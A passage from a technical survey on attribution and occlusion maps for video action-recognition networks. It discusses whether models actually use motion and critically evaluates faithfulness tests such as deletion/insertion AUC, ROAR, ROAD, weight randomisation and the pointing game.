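The first is a generator, a second network that turns one frame into a 16-frame clip. They trained it to produce clips that cause the same activity in C3D's layers as the original clips, without giving it the class labels. Given a frame of a juggler, it adds movement around the hands. This movement is a guess based on the still frame, so it carries no information about how the juggler really moved.

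The second tool chooses the frame by running the generator and C3D on each candidate and keeping the one that gives C3D's highest confidence in any class. It evaluates each candidate separately, so it can't use motion either, but it can avoid an uninformative frame.

| What C3D receives | Points lost on UCF101 | Points lost on Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, repeated | 25 | about 15 |
| Clip generated from one frame | 9 | about 9 |
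| Clip generated from the best frame | 6 | 5 |

On UCF101, about three quarters of the apparent effect of motion was therefore an artefact of how the motion was removed. Most of this artefact came from distribution shift, which also distorts the score when an occlusion method freezes frames. On Kinetics, where frames of the same clip can differ a lot, the choice of frame mattered almost as much as the generator.

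For about 40 percent of the classes in UCF101 and 35 percent in Kinetics, accuracy with the generated clip was no more than one point below accuracy with the original. Huang and colleagues conclude that C3D had not learned to use motion for these classes. This is convincing for "walking with dog", where the generated clip hardly moves, but less so for classes in which the generator adds a lot of movement, since C3D may need some motion there, even if any typical motion will do. Accuracy depended most on the real motion for push-ups in UCF101 and juggling in Kinetics.

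Real motion contributed at most the remaining 6 and 5 points, because a better generator or selector might have recovered more. A selector that was given the correct class, and was scored as successful if any candidate frame led to it, did 11 points better than the original Kinetics clips. However, that selector had many attempts at each clip, and the frames it chose had no visible feature that explained its success.

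### Static and dynamic information inside the network

Accuracy shows what a network can do without motion, but not what its layers represent. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) examined the layers using pairs of altered videos. In a dynamic pair, both videos show the same movement, but a program has repainted them in different styles, so their colours and textures differ. In a static pair, the videos have the same style, but their frames are in a different order. A channel (one feature map) that responds similarly to both videos in static pairs encodes static information, and one that responds similarly to both videos in dynamic pairs encodes dynamic information.

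To score a layer, they average the correlations over its channels. Let S_static and S_dynamic be the results, and S_identical = 1 the correlation between two identical videos. The static share is

exp(S_static) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical)]

and the dynamic share has exp(S_dynamic) on top. These shares have a narrow range. If a layer's correlation is 1 for static pairs and 0 for dynamic pairs, it scores 42 percent static and 16 percent dynamic. The table gives the last layer of two networks, SlowOnly and FastOnly, which are the two pathways of SlowFast trained separately.

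| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 31.6% |

On Kinetics-400, SlowOnly was close to the static end of the range. Most of the 3D CNNs encoded about as much dynamic information as C2D, whose filters cover one frame at a time. The main exception was SlowFast's fast pathway, which encoded more dynamic information when trained with the slow pathway than when trained alone.

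Diving48 was designed to require long-term motion, and its classes are dives that can differ by a single flip or rotation. Surprisingly, networks trained and tested on shuffled Diving48 frames kept much of their accuracy, while those trained on shuffled Something-Something V2 frames lost more. Shuffling leaves every body position in the clip, so the positions themselves may distinguish many of the dives.

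An extended study by the same group, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), also proposed a training method that shifts a network towards dynamic information. However, *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) still describes action classifiers as relying too much on backgrounds, objects and single frames.

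Attribution maps depend on the model's task as well as its training data. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), the maps followed the raised arm and the release of a shot when video models had to recognise the action. When the same family of models had to recognise who was shooting, the maps shifted towards static appearance. The maps alone can't prove that the models used motion to recognise the action, since a raised arm is also visible in a still frame.

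A recent test for video transformers can show that a feature uses several frames. This is hard to show because an object moving left appears in a different place in each frame, so a network could have one feature for "moving left", or separate features for "object here" and "object slightly further left". Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, call this the coupling problem. They made 3,000 artificial videos of a white ball on a grey background, in which the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position then has the same average value in every frame, so its average covariance with the ball's speed is zero. A covariance clearly different from zero shows that the feature uses more than the current frame.

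The test detected such features in all three video transformers examined but not in DINOv2, which processes images one at a time. But removing these features did not consistently hurt accuracy on Something-Something V2 more than removing others. For V-JEPA 2, accuracy fell from 68.1 to 57.8 percent without the motion features, and to 54.0 percent without features that showed little sign of motion. A network can therefore encode motion without relying on it especially heavily, which is a reason to test the class score directly.

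### Freezing and reversing frames

Mänttäri and colleagues did this in two ways, by freezing a selected stretch of the clip, as in their search for the frames that matter most, and by playing it backwards. If the mask covers frames 4 to 8, the network receives the reversed clip as frames 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on. Freezing removes pictures as well as motion, whereas reversing keeps every picture and changes only the order.

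Two of their examples, both for the 3D CNN I3D, show how the operations complement each other. In a clapping video, freezing lowered the class probability from 0.999 to 0.026, but reversing left it at 0.999, because a clap looks much the same backwards. In a video of a camera turning downwards, freezing lowered the class probability from 1.000 to 0.001 and reversing lowered it to 0.011, so the direction of motion mattered too.

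They compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the frames in order. The table gives the F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, and the average mask results. The mask results for Something-Something V2 come from eleven classes on which the two networks performed somewhat similarly.

| Measure | I3D, Something-Something V2 | LSTM, Something-Something V2 | I3D, KTH | LSTM, KTH |
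|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| F1 score, whole videos reversed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Frames in the mask | 6.2 of 16 | 9.9 of 16 | 10.6 of 32 | 15.2 of 32 |
| Drop from freezing minus drop from reversing | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Both networks relied on the direction of time for Something-Something V2 but hardly at all for KTH. I3D's masks were shorter, which suggests that it responds to briefer events. Freezing hurt I3D much more than reversing did, but the gap was smaller for the LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM is relatively more sensitive to order.

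The comparison is uneven, though, because I3D had 12.5 million weights and the LSTM 1.3 million, and the search usually lowered I3D's score further. If freezing barely affects a network, the gap between freezing and reversing can't be large. In the clapping video, for instance, the LSTM's probability was 0.996 before freezing and 0.997 after it. The ratio of the two drops averaged 8.4 for I3D on Something-Something V2. Including videos with almost no drop raised it to 215, so the difference between the drops is more useful.

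Reversal is more informative if one also checks which class the network then predicts. *TT-VidT* (2026) does this for transformers, using pairs of classes in Something-Something V2 that are exact opposites, such as moving two objects closer together and moving them apart. If the reversed clip gets the opposite label, the network has responded to the direction of motion, and if it keeps the original label, the network has relied on appearance. An image model with no access to frame order kept the original label every time, as expected.

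A changed prediction alone does not show that a model uses motion. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) reversed 1,738 clips and found that, of the four models tested, the transformer VideoPrism changed its predictions most often but least often to the opposite action. When V-JEPA 2's prediction changed, it was much more likely to change to the opposite action, for example from pushing to pulling.

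### Separate masks for place and time

Freezing and reversing whole frames can't show where the evidence is. Vasu and colleagues therefore search for two masks at once. The appearance mask M_a has a value for every pixel in every frame, and the motion mask M_m has one value per frame. Both range from 0 to 1, where 1 means "keep". Their main experiments use classifiers with two outputs, one for the verb ("put down") and one for the noun ("plate"). The search works as follows:

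1. Blur everything that the appearance mask doesn't keep:

   x_app = M_a·x + (1−M_a)·blur(x)

2. Keep the frames whose motion-mask value is above 0.5. Replace every other frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, taken from the partly blurred clip.
3. Run the network and compute −log p(noun) − log p(verb), where p is the probability of the noun or verb it chose for the original clip. This is small if the changed clip preserves both.
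4. Add a penalty if either mask keeps more than its budget, a penalty for scattered pixels, and the separation penalty.
5. Adjust both masks to reduce the total, and repeat for 500 steps.

The separation penalty is the average of M_a·(1−M_m) over all pixels and frames. It stops the appearance mask from highlighting pixels in frames that the network never receives. Suppose the motion mask keeps two of eight frames and the appearance mask highlights 20 percent of every frame. The penalty is 0.2 × 6/8 = 0.15, and it falls to zero once the highlights are only in the two kept frames.

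The budget penalty applies only when a mask exceeds its limit, whereas STEP's also penalises a mask for being too small. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, the pixel limit was 20 percent, and the masks used 10.3 percent on average.

Like STEP, the search needs the network's gradient. Choosing one frame to copy is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so the method copies a single frame when it runs the network but computes the gradient as if it had blended several. The search takes about 12 seconds per clip.

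The "motion" mask marks when the evidence appears. Freezing removes what a frame shows by itself as well as any movement, so a frame can be necessary for its appearance alone. The number of kept frames is more informative about motion, since a prediction that stays the same with only one kept frame doesn't require movement.

### Results on a convolutional network

One of the two networks tested was TSM, a convolutional network that exchanges information between frames by shifting some feature maps one step in time. It received eight frames per clip. For comparison, Vasu and colleagues added a motion mask to extremal perturbation (EP) and STEP. The table shows how the motion masks performed on two sets of first-person kitchen videos, EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, and on Something-Something V2.

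| Dataset and method | Frames kept | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Kept frames preserve the prediction | Removing them changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, two masks | 24.5% | 0.21 | 0.66 | 98% | 62% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, extended EP | 61.5% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 33% | 20% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, extended STEP | 89.8% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 65% | 21% |
| EGTEA, two masks | 37.9% | 0.25 | 0.79 | 99% | 82% |
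| EGTEA, extended EP | 61.6% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 87% | 11% |
| EGTEA, extended STEP | 81.8% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 96% | 12% |
| Something-Something V2, two masks | 22.1% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 13% | 62% |
| Something-Something V2, extended EP | 64.4% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 55% | 47% |
| Something-Something V2, extended STEP | 86.7% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 93% | 61% |

On the two kitchen datasets, the frames kept by the two-mask method (about 25 percent on EPIC-Kitchens and 38 percent on EGTEA) preserved almost every prediction, and removing them harmed the predictions far more than removing the frames chosen by the other methods. The two-mask method also had the lowest motion deletion AUC on TimeSformer. On EPIC-Kitchens, its AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for extended EP.

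However, the motion test doesn't isolate motion, because it starts from a clip that each method's own appearance mask has already blurred. Because of the separation penalty, most of the sharp pixels in the two-mask clip are in the kept frames. When the test removes those frames, it probably replaces them with almost completely blurred ones, so the score falls partly because the object disappears. In an ablation on EGTEA, adding the separation penalty reduced the motion deletion AUC from 0.48 to 0.08, which fits this explanation. The lead over the other methods is therefore only partly evidence that the mask found the right moments.

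A very low deletion AUC can be a sign of failure. When Vasu and colleagues made the separation penalty very weak on Something-Something V2, the motion deletion AUC fell to 0.026, but the motion mask had collapsed, so the kept frames preserved only about 4 percent of the predictions.

### Does insertion AUC favour larger masks?

The two-mask method did less well on insertion AUC. Vasu and colleagues attribute this to the measure and offer a proof that it favours larger masks. The proof compares two binary masks. The smaller keeps a share a₁ of the clip, and the larger keeps the same pixels plus some others, for a total share of a₂. Insertion restores each mask's pixels first, so the two curves are the same up to a₁.

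The proof then assumes that the smaller mask's curve stays flat until the whole clip is back, because its remaining pixels carry no evidence. It also assumes that the larger mask's curve keeps rising between a₁ and a₂, with a slope of at least σ. The gap between the curves contains a triangle with a base of a₂ − a₁ and a height of σ(a₂ − a₁), so

AUC of the larger mask − AUC of the smaller mask ≥ ½ σ (a₂ − a₁)²

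With shares of 0.1 and 0.5 and a slope of 1, the larger mask's advantage is at least 0.08. If the smaller mask covers all the evidence, both masks have the same deletion AUC, because the score reaches its lowest level before the masks differ.

The assumptions for insertion conflict, though. The proof assumes that the smaller mask contains all the evidence, but the larger mask's curve can rise only if its extra pixels contain evidence too. If they do, the larger mask's better score is arguably justified, so the proof doesn't show that insertion AUC rewards useless pixels.

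Vasu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment with artificial masks. A fixed share of each mask's pixels came from a gradient-based ranking, and the rest were random. When they enlarged the masks from 5 to 60 percent of the clip, insertion AUC rose by 16 to 61 percent, depending on that share, while deletion AUC improved by only 9 to 12 percent. But the larger masks also contained more of the highly ranked pixels, so the gains can't be attributed to size alone. The safest conclusion is that insertion scores are hard to compare between masks of very different sizes.

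### Where the separation breaks down

The worst result in the table is poor even allowing for the size of the masks. On Something-Something V2, the kept frames preserved the prediction in only 13 percent of clips, although the search was designed to preserve it. Two frames out of eight are apparently too few for most of these actions. The frames selected by the motion mask were often necessary for the prediction but rarely sufficient.

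The masks also separate noun from verb less cleanly than their names suggest. The search adds the noun and verb terms together, so each term can influence both masks. Vasu and colleagues measured the size of each term's gradient for each mask on 200 EGTEA clips. The verb's gradient was typically 0.85 times the noun's for the appearance mask, and the noun's was typically 1.23 times the verb's for the motion mask. The motion mask may therefore highlight a frame because it shows the plate clearly.

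Classifiers with only one output have no separate noun and verb to begin with. For these, the method adds a term that rewards agreement between the motion mask and the amount of optical flow in each frame:

L_flow = 1 − cos(M_m, flow)

This term favours frames with a lot of movement, whether or not the network uses them. In a test on 50 clips from Something-Something V2, the correlation between the motion mask and the flow was 0.37 with the term and −0.21 without it. The masks kept 67 percent of the frames with the term and 38 percent without it. The main experiment used a different selection of clips and kept 22 percent, so results on this dataset seem to vary considerably. Because the term pushes the map towards moving frames, the map may mislead a user who wants to know whether the network relies on motion.

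### The case of "wash"

The method may be most useful for finding predictions that don't need motion. Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by the verb TSM predicted, then looked for verbs where the masks kept few frames and confidence was high. "Wash" ranked first, with motion masks that kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames and a confidence of about 90 percent. The network may recognise washing from the sink and running water rather than from hand movements.

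They call this a hypothesis to test, because a mask alone can't establish that the network takes such a shortcut. There were only five "wash" clips, and an average below one means that the mask kept no frames in at least one of them. With no kept frame to copy, the published formula selects from the discarded frames according to their small remaining mask values. It may select different sources for different frames, so the network may not have received a still image.

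The proposed test replaces every frame with the single frame that contains the most appearance evidence. If the network recognises washing from the sink, its confidence should hardly change, but it should fall for an action the network recognises from motion. A second test would keep the appearance but alter the movement.

The first test is more informative when the confidence stays high, because a still image is then enough for this prediction. If the confidence falls, the prediction may depend on motion, or the network may be reacting to an unnatural clip, as C3D often did in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. For a 16-frame clip, a user with only black-box access can test all 16 still images and one reversed clip in 17 passes.

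## How are occlusion maps tested, and can the tests be trusted?

No trained video classifier has a known correct attribution map, so researchers test maps indirectly. Some tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and record the class score. Others change the network to see whether the map changes too, or compare the map with hand-drawn boxes. Each test measures something narrower than faithfulness, and the results often conflict.

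### Deletion and insertion

A good deletion AUC is meant to show that the network needs the top-ranked pixels, and a good insertion AUC is meant to show that those pixels are enough. But both tests run the network on masked clips, as occlusion sensitivity does to make its maps. If black patches themselves lower the network's score, a map made with them gets a better result on a test that also uses black pixels, because the same artefact affects both.

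The circularity is complete in a measure called faithfulness, one of several that Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined. It replaces one pixel at a time and compares the score drop with the map's value R_i at that pixel:

F = correlation between R_i and f(x) − f(x with pixel i replaced), over the tested pixels i

Occlusion sensitivity with a one-pixel patch measures this same score drop. An occlusion map made with that patch and the same fill would therefore score a perfect 1, even if the network were reacting only to the fill.

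Deletion and insertion can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. In the tests by Uchiyama and colleagues, SmoothGrad had the best deletion AUC and the worst insertion AUC in all six combinations of dataset and network. On UCF101 with R3D, its deletion AUC was 0.058 and the next best was 0.146, while its insertion AUC was 0.357 and the next worst was 0.560. Grad-CAM came last on deletion and second on insertion.

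Deletion and insertion tests can legitimately disagree when the evidence is redundant, because a region can then be sufficient for the classification without being necessary. Deletion measures the network's output without the highly ranked pixels, while insertion measures its output when little else is visible. With the same fill, restoring the top 30 percent of the pixels produces the same clip as deleting the bottom 70 percent, so insertion amounts to deletion that starts with the least important pixels.

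The shape of the highlighted area also seems to matter. Li, Wang and colleagues, who developed STEP, examined the tests for video in a longer paper, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021). They found that random maps beat Grad-CAM on deletion. In one example, they deleted the 20 percent of pixels ranked highest in each map. The scene was easier to recognise after the random deletion, yet the class score was lower. They argue that many small, scattered holes act like an adversarial input and lower the score even if they miss everything important.

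This would help explain SmoothGrad's results, since its maps consist largely of small scattered spots. Deleting these spots disrupts the network, but inserting them into an empty clip gives it little to recognise. Grad-CAM's large blobs have the opposite effect. Occlusion maps are closer to Grad-CAM's because their bumps are at least as wide as the patch. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score combines the two effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

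### Remove and retrain

Deletion tests leave it unclear whether the score falls because evidence has gone or because the network has never seen such a damaged input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two:

1. Train the network as usual and make an attribution map for every training and test input.
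2. Choose a share, such as 30 percent, and replace that share of the highest-ranked pixels in every input with a constant value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the changed training inputs, and measure its accuracy on the changed test inputs.
4. Repeat with other shares. Train several networks for each share, because two training runs never give quite the same accuracy. Hooker and colleagues trained five.

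A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Because the new network has seen the fill throughout its training, distribution shift is no longer an obvious explanation for the drop.

But the result comes from a different network than the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises diving only by the pool. A faithful map ranks the pool first, so step 2 removes it. The new network then learns to recognise the diver instead, its accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues themselves note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is gone. In video, that could mean removing the same object from most of the frames.

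ROAR also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five shares with three runs each. This required 120 training runs, so the paper could not report the test on ImageNet. With video, computing the maps alone can take too long. At the 4.76 seconds per clip that Uchiyama and colleagues needed for a cuboid scan, maps for the 306,245 clips of Kinetics-400 would take about 17 days, before any retraining. The result is also an average for the method, so it can't show whether the map of a particular clip is good.

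Li and colleagues ran a retraining test on video, but only for R(2+1)D on the 24 classes of UCF101 that have bounding boxes. They kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest, testing six levels from 5 to 90 percent kept, so higher accuracy indicated a better explanation. STEP was clearly ahead when only 5 or 10 percent of the pixels remained, and Grad-CAM came closer from 30 percent upwards. The comparison did not include an occlusion map.

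### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from where pixels were removed. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints over it, and the new network can get the answer from the position of the painted area. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

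In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that masks can leak a lot of information about an image's class. They trained a network on only the masks for images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With one method's masks, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network given the complete photographs.

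They describe the leak with mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If x′ is the changed picture, C the class and M the mask, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that the new network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term is the information the mask would still add once x′ is known. If the fill is a flat colour, the mask is plainly visible in x′, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the leaked information, I(C; M).

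Their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore makes the holes hard to see:

1. Remove the highest-ranked pixels.
2. Replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where removed pixels touch, their values depend on one another, so the program solves the equations for all of them together.
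3. Add a little random noise, so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.
4. Run the original network and record its accuracy.

Skipping the retraining avoids the objection that ROAR explains a different network. Rong and colleagues justify this by comparing how eight methods ranked with and without retraining. When the most important pixels were removed first, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 with a flat fill and 0.84 with the new fill. The new fill also reduced the conflict between removal orders. With retraining, the correlation between the ranking from removing the most important pixels first and the ranking from removing the least important first was −0.01 with a flat fill and 0.61 with the new one. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

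The ROAD paper tests the method only on photographs. Applying it to video would require deciding whether a pixel's neighbours include pixels in the previous and next frames. If they do, a region removed for only a few frames of a slow scene is filled with almost its original content, so the test removes very little. If they don't, each frame is filled separately, with its own noise, and the filled area may flicker.

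### Blurring a map improves its score

ROAR and ROAD have another weakness that matters for occlusion maps. Blurring a finished map doesn't involve the network at all, so it can't add information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, express this as

I(Z; blurred map | X) ≤ I(Z; map | X)

where X is the image and Z stands for the network and the explanation method. A test of faithfulness should therefore not systematically prefer the blurred map. Song and colleagues compared plain and blurred maps on three image datasets, with nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels, which makes 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Many of the individual differences were small, and blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth already.

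The likely reason is that a compact hole destroys more of a picture than scattered ones do. Song and colleagues removed half of every picture in a set of bird photographs. The retrained network was 71 percent accurate when they removed random single pixels, but 28 percent accurate when they removed one random rectangle. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two smoother methods.

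Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which the most faithful map gets the worst possible score. Each pixel is randomly black or white, and the correct label depends only on the first. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A faithful map ranks the second pixel highest, so ROAR removes it, and the new network still predicts every label correctly from the first pixel. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest, regardless of the network, gets the best possible score because removing that pixel reduces the new network's accuracy to chance.

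A sliding patch blurs the occlusion map, which probably gives the map an advantage in these tests over one made of fine dots. A wider patch could also score better than a narrow one without being more faithful.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that takes much less computation. It replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and makes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network has learned. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM, failed this test. A method that fails may be acting largely as an edge detector, whose output can look like an explanation because objects have edges.

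An occlusion map passes the randomisation test almost by construction. Each value in the map is a difference between two outputs of the network, f(x) − f(m·x + (1−m)·v), so replacing f with another function replaces every value. The new map may still partly resemble the old one, because a random network can react more strongly when the patch covers a high-contrast area, but there is no reason for the old map to reappear. When Uchiyama and colleagues randomised R3D, their maps degraded, which showed that the method uses the network, but this already follows from the formula.

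Checking whether the map changes when the network's weights are randomised would not reveal most of the errors that matter for occlusion. The network's reaction to a black patch on an empty wall depends on the weights, so a map made up only of such reactions would also change. The output of a faulty program that drew every score drop 50 pixels too far to the left would change as well.

*READ* reports results for four methods on VideoMamba, a network that processes the patches of a clip one after another and keeps a running memory of them. It is neither convolutional nor a transformer. After randomisation, no method's maps had a correlation above 0.06 with the originals on Something-Something V2. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation, 0.01, and so passed most clearly, but it scored worst of the four on insertion minus deletion.

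Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that the outcome depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a failure in one setting doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights in general. Some methods that failed the original test later passed a version that accounts for the dataset.

Changing the class is a more informative test of an occlusion map. *READ* compares the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. The average correlation between the two maps ranged from 0.32 for integrated gradients to 0.71 for Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. With occlusion, this comparison needs no extra passes, because every run of the network returns scores for all classes. If the maps for "Diving" and "Playing Violin" look alike, they probably show where the patch disturbs the network, whatever the class. Similar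 maps for "Diving" and "Cliff Diving" would be less suspicious, since both classes involve water.

### Boxes and opinions

The pointing game could show whether a map finds an object that people consider relevant. That is useful for locating objects, but it measures faithfulness only if the network uses those objects. Li and colleagues give an example from basketball videos, in which the smallest region that kept the score high contained the backboard and not the player. A map that correctly highlighted the backboard would miss the box around the player in every frame.

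The test is also easier to pass than it looks. On video, the map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box or within 7 pixels of it. If the frame is 112 pixels wide and a person fills a box of 30 by 60 pixels, the box covers 14 percent of the frame, but the area that counts as a hit covers 26 percent. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a random point would score a hit.

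*READ* reports two such controls, on 300 clips from Something-Something V2 with boxes around hands and objects. A random map scored a hit in 44 percent of the frames. A fixed map that always peaks in the centre of the frame scored 70 percent, the same as integrated gradients and more than Layer-CAM's 66 percent. The centre map uses neither the video nor the network, but it does well because people tend to film what interests them near the middle of the frame. The two best methods scored 81 and 90 percent, so the pointing game can distinguish some maps from a fixed guess, but a score of 70 percent on these clips is no evidence in favour of a method.

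The pointing game alone can make an estimate look more accurate than the exact method it approximates. The approximated tube method only estimates the exact method's score drops, yet on UCF101 it beat the exact method in the pointing game with both networks, while doing worse on insertion minus deletion.

Human ratings, such as those Gaya-Morey and colleagues collected from three experts, have the same limit. They can show whether people find a map easy to read. To test whether people learn anything about the network from the map, researchers could show it to them, name a region, and ask how far the score will fall when that region is hidden.

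### Do the tests agree with each other?

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychology, where a test that gives inconsistent results can't be valid. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps of 10,000 test images with four explanation methods. As a control, they added an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

The rankings depended on the fill and on the order of deletion. When they deleted the most important pixels first, a method called gradient times input ranked best with the dataset average as the fill, and SHAP ranked best with random colours. When they deleted the least important pixels first, which resembles insertion, the rankings reversed and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low values to flat areas such as sky, and replacing a flat area with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

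To measure whether a test ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if a test ranks the methods in the same order for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found for any version of any test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. When alpha is low, the method that scores best on average may not have produced the best map of a particular image. A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the test is wrong, because one method may really be better on some images and worse on others.

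Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the tests with one another across images. For SHAP, the drop in class score when the most important pixels were removed first had a correlation of 0.77 with the drop when the least important were removed first. A large drop is a good result in the first test and a bad one in the second, so the images on which SHAP did well in one test were often those on which it did badly in the other. Probably some images lose their class score whichever pixels are deleted. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they used one network and one dataset, so their results show what can go wrong with these tests but don't measure how often it happens.

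Li and colleagues developed a similar measure for video. For each pair of videos p and q, they computed the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings of methods, then averaged over all pairs:

α = Σ w_p w_q ρ(p, q) / Σ w_p w_q

The weight w_p is the share of methods that beat a random map on video p, so videos where random maps do well count less. They applied this to five gradient and activation methods. Insertion was much more reliable than deletion, whether they changed the pixels in small squares or in groups of similar colour. They left deletion out of the rest of their comparison.

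This is the best evidence so far that insertion is the safer choice for video, but a test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. If smooth maps always scored higher on insertion, the test would rank the methods the same way for every video and get a high α. Li and colleagues found that methods with smooth, continuous maps did score higher. On Something-Something V2 with R(2+1)D, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 and STEP only 0.39, although Grad-CAM's map had just two distinct time steps for 16 frames. Li and colleagues had excluded Grad-CAM from a test of timing in their earlier paper for this reason. They suggest that 3D CNNs may depend on large continuous regions. It may also be that large blocks score higher on insertion whatever the network, and these results are consistent with both explanations.

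### Scoring time and space separately

A single score may also fail to show whether a video map is right about the place or the moment. *READ* therefore runs deletion and insertion in three ways. One version ranks and removes whole frames, another removes patches within each frame, and a joint version ranks the patches from all frames together. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for the small version of VideoMamba, where higher is better. READ is also the name of the paper's method, which works out how much each patch contributed to the network's memory. MambaLRP traces the class score back through the layers.

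| Map | Something-Something V2, time | Something-Something V2, space | Something-Something V2, joint | COIN, time | COIN, space | COIN, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.253 | 0.564 | 0.610 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.364 | 0.390 | 0.298 | 0.467 | 0.547 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.063 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.138 | 0.250 | 0.265 |
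| Centre of the frame | −0.010 | 0.101 | 0.100 | −0.003 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.031 | −0.031 | −0.018 | −0.032 | −0.032 |

On COIN, READ was better at ranking frames and MambaLRP was better at ranking patches, but the joint score shows only that MambaLRP was ahead overall. In every row of the results, the joint score is much closer to the spatial score than to the temporal score. The usual deletion and insertion tests on video are joint tests, so a good result may be weak evidence that the map finds the right moment. The study did not test an occlusion map or a convolutional network, but anyone can run the frame version of the test on an occlusion map by averaging the map's values within each frame.

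COIN also marks when each step of a task begins and ends. A randomly chosen frame fell inside the marked step in 44 to 52 percent of clips, depending on network size. Integrated gradients and MambaLRP scored within a few points of that, and only READ consistently scored higher, at 53 to 59 percent. Without the random control, a hit rate of 50 percent might have seemed like a modest success.

Some methods had a fixed bias towards the beginning of the clip. Over 300 Kinetics-400 clips, the first of the 16 frames had the highest value in 87 percent of Layer-CAM's maps and 67 percent of MambaLRP's, compared with 6 percent expected by chance. VideoMamba processes the first frame last in one of its two passes over the clip, just before it reads out the result, which could raise that frame's values whatever it shows. When the researchers checked this with clips of pure noise, MambaLRP still gave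 the early frames higher values.

### Checks that anyone can run

Noise clips are a useful control for occlusion too. If the maps of 20 noise clips all peak in the same place, the bias comes from the network's design, the fill or the way the program combines overlapping masks, and it will also be present in the maps of real clips.

Repeating the scan with different settings is also worthwhile. Three patch sizes and three fills make nine maps, which take around 17 seconds per clip at about 500 passes per map and the speed of Uchiyama and colleagues' tube scan. Shifting the grid by half a stride shows whether a peak depends on where the patches fall. One way to compare two maps is to select the top 10 percent of each and measure how much of the selections overlap. Two random maps would share about 10 percent of their selections, so an overlap of 15 percent means that the settings largely determined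 the result.

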